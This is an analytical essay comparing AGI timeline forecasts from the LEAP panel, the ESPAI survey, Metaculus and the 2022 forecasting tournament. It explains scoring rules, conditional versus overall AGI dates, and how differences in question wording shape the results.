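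Panelists spend much longer on their answers than ESPAI respondents do. Each LEAP survey has five or six questions, and the median expert took 44 minutes over it, while the median superforecaster took 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is one example. If a panelist believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p, the expected score is

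q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%. The incentive works only when the outcome is known soon enough to reward accurate forecasts, so it does little for forecasts about 2050.

### Separating doubt from disagreement

Unlike the ESPAI's aggregate curve, LEAP's results show how much of the spread comes from each person's uncertainty and how much from disagreement among panelists. LEAP usually asks panelists for three percentiles of an uncertain quantity, such as the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's answers, then divide the total variance into individual uncertainty and disagreement.

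Across all the questions of this kind in the first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from panelists' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The split varied with the time span. In forecasts of the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI, panelists' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. The total standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030.

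The split depends on the distributions that the analysts fit, especially on how they extend them beyond the answers. But even a rough split shows that the choice of experts can matter a great deal, because about half of the spread comes from disagreement among them rather than from doubt they all share.

### The same people nine months later

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat an earlier question. Panelists had first answered it in 2025, when they forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

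The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

The rise can't come from a change in who answered, because these are the same people. Such a change could have contributed to the ESPAI's 13-year move between 2022 and 2023. LEAP has a smaller version of this problem because people drop out. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and by 4% between the second and third. The repeated question was about AI's importance, and the report gives no earlier answers about AGI, so it doesn't show whether panelists had changed their AGI dates.

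### An AGI date with a condition attached

The eighth survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system still qualifies if it falls short on up to a tenth of the useful non-physical tasks in these jobs. The next table compares this definition with that of HLMI.

| | HLMI in the ESPAI | AGI in LEAP |
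|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Share of that work | All of it | At least 90% |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Lower than human labor | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale |
| Who decides | Nobody is named | A majority of LEAP panelists |

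AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in some ways, because the machine doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at some tasks and can cost more than a person. It is harder in others, because the machine must beat excellent professionals, be on the market and convince a panel. It therefore isn't obvious which should come first.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens before 2100.

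The year 2050 is therefore a conditional date. To find the overall probability by year t, one multiplies the two parts:

P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, given before 2100)

For the experts this gives:

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the points for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance is therefore about seven years too early. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

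The size of the error depends on the first answer. If a person gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100, their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 53%, so the two dates are almost the same. If they give it a 60% chance, the conditional curve must reach 83%, which may take decades longer. If they give it a 40% chance, their overall probability never reaches 50% before 2100, but the second part still produces a date.

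The two-part question lets people express doubt that AGI will ever arrive. The ESPAI analysis removes that doubt because a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%. But the two-part question doesn't separate "never" from "later than 2100", so the remaining 20% covers both.

### Why multiplying the medians is only approximate

The calculation above multiplies the medians of two separate questions. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, those medians may come from different people, and the published figures don't show which answers came from the same person.

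Suppose that three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%. Given arrival before 2100, they put the chance by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, so multiplying them always gives 40%. The median of the three people's overall chances depends on who gave which answer:

| Chance by 2050, given arrival, from the people who said 60%, 80% and 100% | Their overall chances by 2050 | Median |
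|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 90% | 12%, 40%, 90% | 40% |
| 90%, 20%, 50% | 54%, 16%, 50% | 50% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 30%, 72%, 20% | 30% |

The shortcut gives the exact answer in the top row, where the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest. Real panelists plausibly follow the same pattern, which is a reason to think 40% is not far off. But getting the exact figure requires multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median. Readers would not need the shortcut if the Institute published the overall medians beside the conditional ones.

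### A forecast of other people's opinions

The 80% is the chance that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may differ from the chance that it does exist. A panelist might expect the panel to recognize AGI some years after it arrives, or to announce it too soon. An earlier LEAP question shows how easily researchers can report a forecast of this kind as a forecast of something else.

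In the November 2025 version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" progress. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave the "slow" scenario a 28% chance.

The panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability. A footnote in the paper gave yet another version, in which panelists estimated the probability that the panel would choose each scenario.

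A forecast share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose Gwen gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say it did. Her expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Hugo is certain progress will be moderate but expects 24% of the panel to call it rapid. Both answer 24%, although Gwen's probability of rapid progress is 20% and Hugo's is zero.

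Gwen's best answer also depends on the scoring. Under squared error, which the Institute used, it is her expected share, 24%. Under absolute error, it is the median of her forecast, 10%. It seems unlikely that many panelists worked this out while reading scenarios more than three pages long.

After readers objected, the Institute corrected the wording in the paper and the post that announced it, but left the numbers the same. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

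The Institute had a good reason to ask about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so nobody could score a direct forecast of it, but anyone can count votes. The Institute argued that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, which rest on many other questions, and that seems right for the paper as a whole. The correction fixes the description of this question but can't show how panelists understood the question when they answered. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it, and others probably did too.

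Another objection is that no scenario described a stall in AI progress. The original paper described slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities, but the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less progress than that had no better option, so the 28% is a poor measure of how many people expect AI to stall.

The 2026 AGI question is clearer because it explicitly asks for a probability, but the answer still combines a belief about AGI with a belief about the panel. If someone gives AGI a 75% chance before 2100, expects the panel to recognize it with 95% probability, and sees a 20% chance of a false announcement otherwise, they would answer 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 76%. That is close to their own probability of AGI, but the two would diverge for a sceptic who considers AGI very unlikely and expects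 the panel to accept something less as AGI. Asking separately for each person's own probability of AGI would remove the ambiguity, although nobody could score the answer without a judge.

### Curves drawn by forecasters

On Metaculus, a forecaster answering a question about a date shapes a whole probability curve and, unlike an ESPAI respondent, can see it and correct it. The forecaster therefore decides how the curve runs between and beyond a few points, although the tool makes only some curves easy to produce and few people have firm opinions about every year.

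Each Metaculus question covers a fixed range of years. Forecasters who think the event might come later can leave part of their probability beyond the end of the range. If the combined curve has 30% beyond the range, the site's median is the year in which the curve reaches 50% of the total, not half of the 70% inside. A Metaculus median is therefore comparable to LEAP's overall date of about 2057, not its conditional date of 2050.

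Metaculus combines the individual curves and gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. This keeps the result up to date, but a question with almost two thousand forecasters may mostly reflect those who visited recently. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that an aggregate can move entirely because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. LEAP can check for this by comparing each person's answers, which isn't possible for someone who sees only the Metaculus median.

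Two questions attract the most attention. In Metaculus's list of 26 July 2026, the median for the first "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900. Both questions require a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test:

- For weakly general AI, the other tests are a set of reading puzzles, the mathematics section of a university entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Software alone can pass them all.
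- For the first general AI system, judges spend two hours trying to expose the machine. It must also answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty and physically assemble a model car.

Both lists fall far short of covering every task or occupation. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to run a hospital ward or a building site, so both dates should fall well before HLMI if forecasters read the criteria literally.

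On 31 October 2022, the medians were 2028 for the weaker system and 2040 for the stronger one, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the almost four years since, the date for the weaker system has hardly changed, while the date for the stronger one has moved about eight years earlier. The change since 2025 is less clear. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on thresholds like these had shrunk from 50 years to five years from 2025, which would mean about 2030. The median for the stronger system in July 2026 is later than that, but their figure is too rough to prove that forecasters have become more cautious.

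### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already compared experts with superforecasters in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The tournament rewarded accuracy and arguments that helped others become more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

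In one question, superforecasters and experts estimated when a single "advanced AI" system would exist that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The median was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, but only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. Just nine of the experts specialized in AI, and their median was also 2046.

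Other questions in the tournament, and in a follow-up survey over the next few months, used different targets:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: 50% date, with 90% range | 2060 (2035 to 2120) | 2046 (2029 to 2097) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Follow-up: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
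| Follow-up: world output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The questions about Bostrom used one philosopher as the judge, much as LEAP later used its panel. A straight line between the two probabilities gives a 50% date of about 2077 for superforecasters, 17 years later than their date for advanced AI, and about 2056 for experts, 10 years later than theirs.

The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. The superforecasters as a group gave this AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, although those who answered the date question had given advanced AI even odds of arriving by 2060. The definition probably explains much of the difference, because advanced AI only had to pass four tests, which is far less than replacing all labor. It can't explain all of the difference with certainty,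 because the follow-up also drew 78 superforecasters, more than twice as many as the date question, and they answered without discussion or a reward for accuracy.

The tournament can also be compared unusually closely with Metaculus, because Hadshar gives the site's medians for the day the tournament closed. The tournament's definition of advanced AI resembled Metaculus's definition of its first general AI system, with a video game in place of the model car. If learning a game is easier than assembling a model with robotic hands, the tournament's dates should have been earlier than the site's 2040, but they were six years later among experts and 20 years later among superforecasters. The difference in definitions can't explain a gap in that direction, so the cause must be who was forecasting or how each project collected and combined the forecasts.

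In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a conditional date three years earlier than its experts did, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts'. Each project used one definition for both groups, so the wording can't explain the gap between them. But the two projects had different members, and LEAP's experts include many more people who work on AI.

### Where the gap with the ESPAI comes from

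The latest ESPAI date for HLMI is 2042, while LEAP's experts give an overall 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. LEAP asked 16 months later, but that gap doesn't explain its later date, because its panelists had, if anything, come to expect more from AI in that time.

About seven of the 15 years in the gap come from counting the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. An analyst who ignored that chance would report 2050 from the same answers. In the ESPAI's fitted curves, much of the same doubt appears as later arrival dates.

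The mix of professions is probably a small factor. LEAP includes policy specialists and economists, whom the ESPAI would rarely invite, and economists might be expected to be more sceptical. But Murphy and colleagues found that the four expert groups differed little on the questions in the first three surveys, and seldom by more than chance would produce. Those questions were not about AGI dates, so the evidence is indirect. The comparison also doesn't show whether LEAP's prominent computer scientists think like the much broader population of authors in the ESPAI.

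The question format may have had the opposite effect. LEAP panelists were given a condition and answered with years. This resembles the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, which produced earlier dates than its fixed-years format. If the same effect applies to LEAP, its date would have been even later with a list of fixed years.

The published figures are not enough to separate the effect of the definition from that of the pooling rule. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways and harder in others, and nobody has asked the same group about both. LEAP reports medians of answers, while the ESPAI averages whole curves. Recalculating LEAP's date with the ESPAI's method would require each panelist's answers to both parts of the AGI question.

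The Metaculus forecast is even harder to compare with the ESPAI's, because the forecasters, question, timing and method all differ. It puts the first general AI system in 2032, ten years before the ESPAI's 2042. Volunteers made it 19 months later, on a site where they could see the combined forecast and change their own. They were also forecasting when a system would pass a short list of tests, which is an easier target. That must account for some of the gap, but how much is unknown.

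The Institute could settle part of this with a simple experiment on the LEAP panel. If it gave a random half of the panel the ESPAI's HLMI question and the other half its own AGI question, both in the same two-part format, the difference between their answers would measure the effect of the definition alone.
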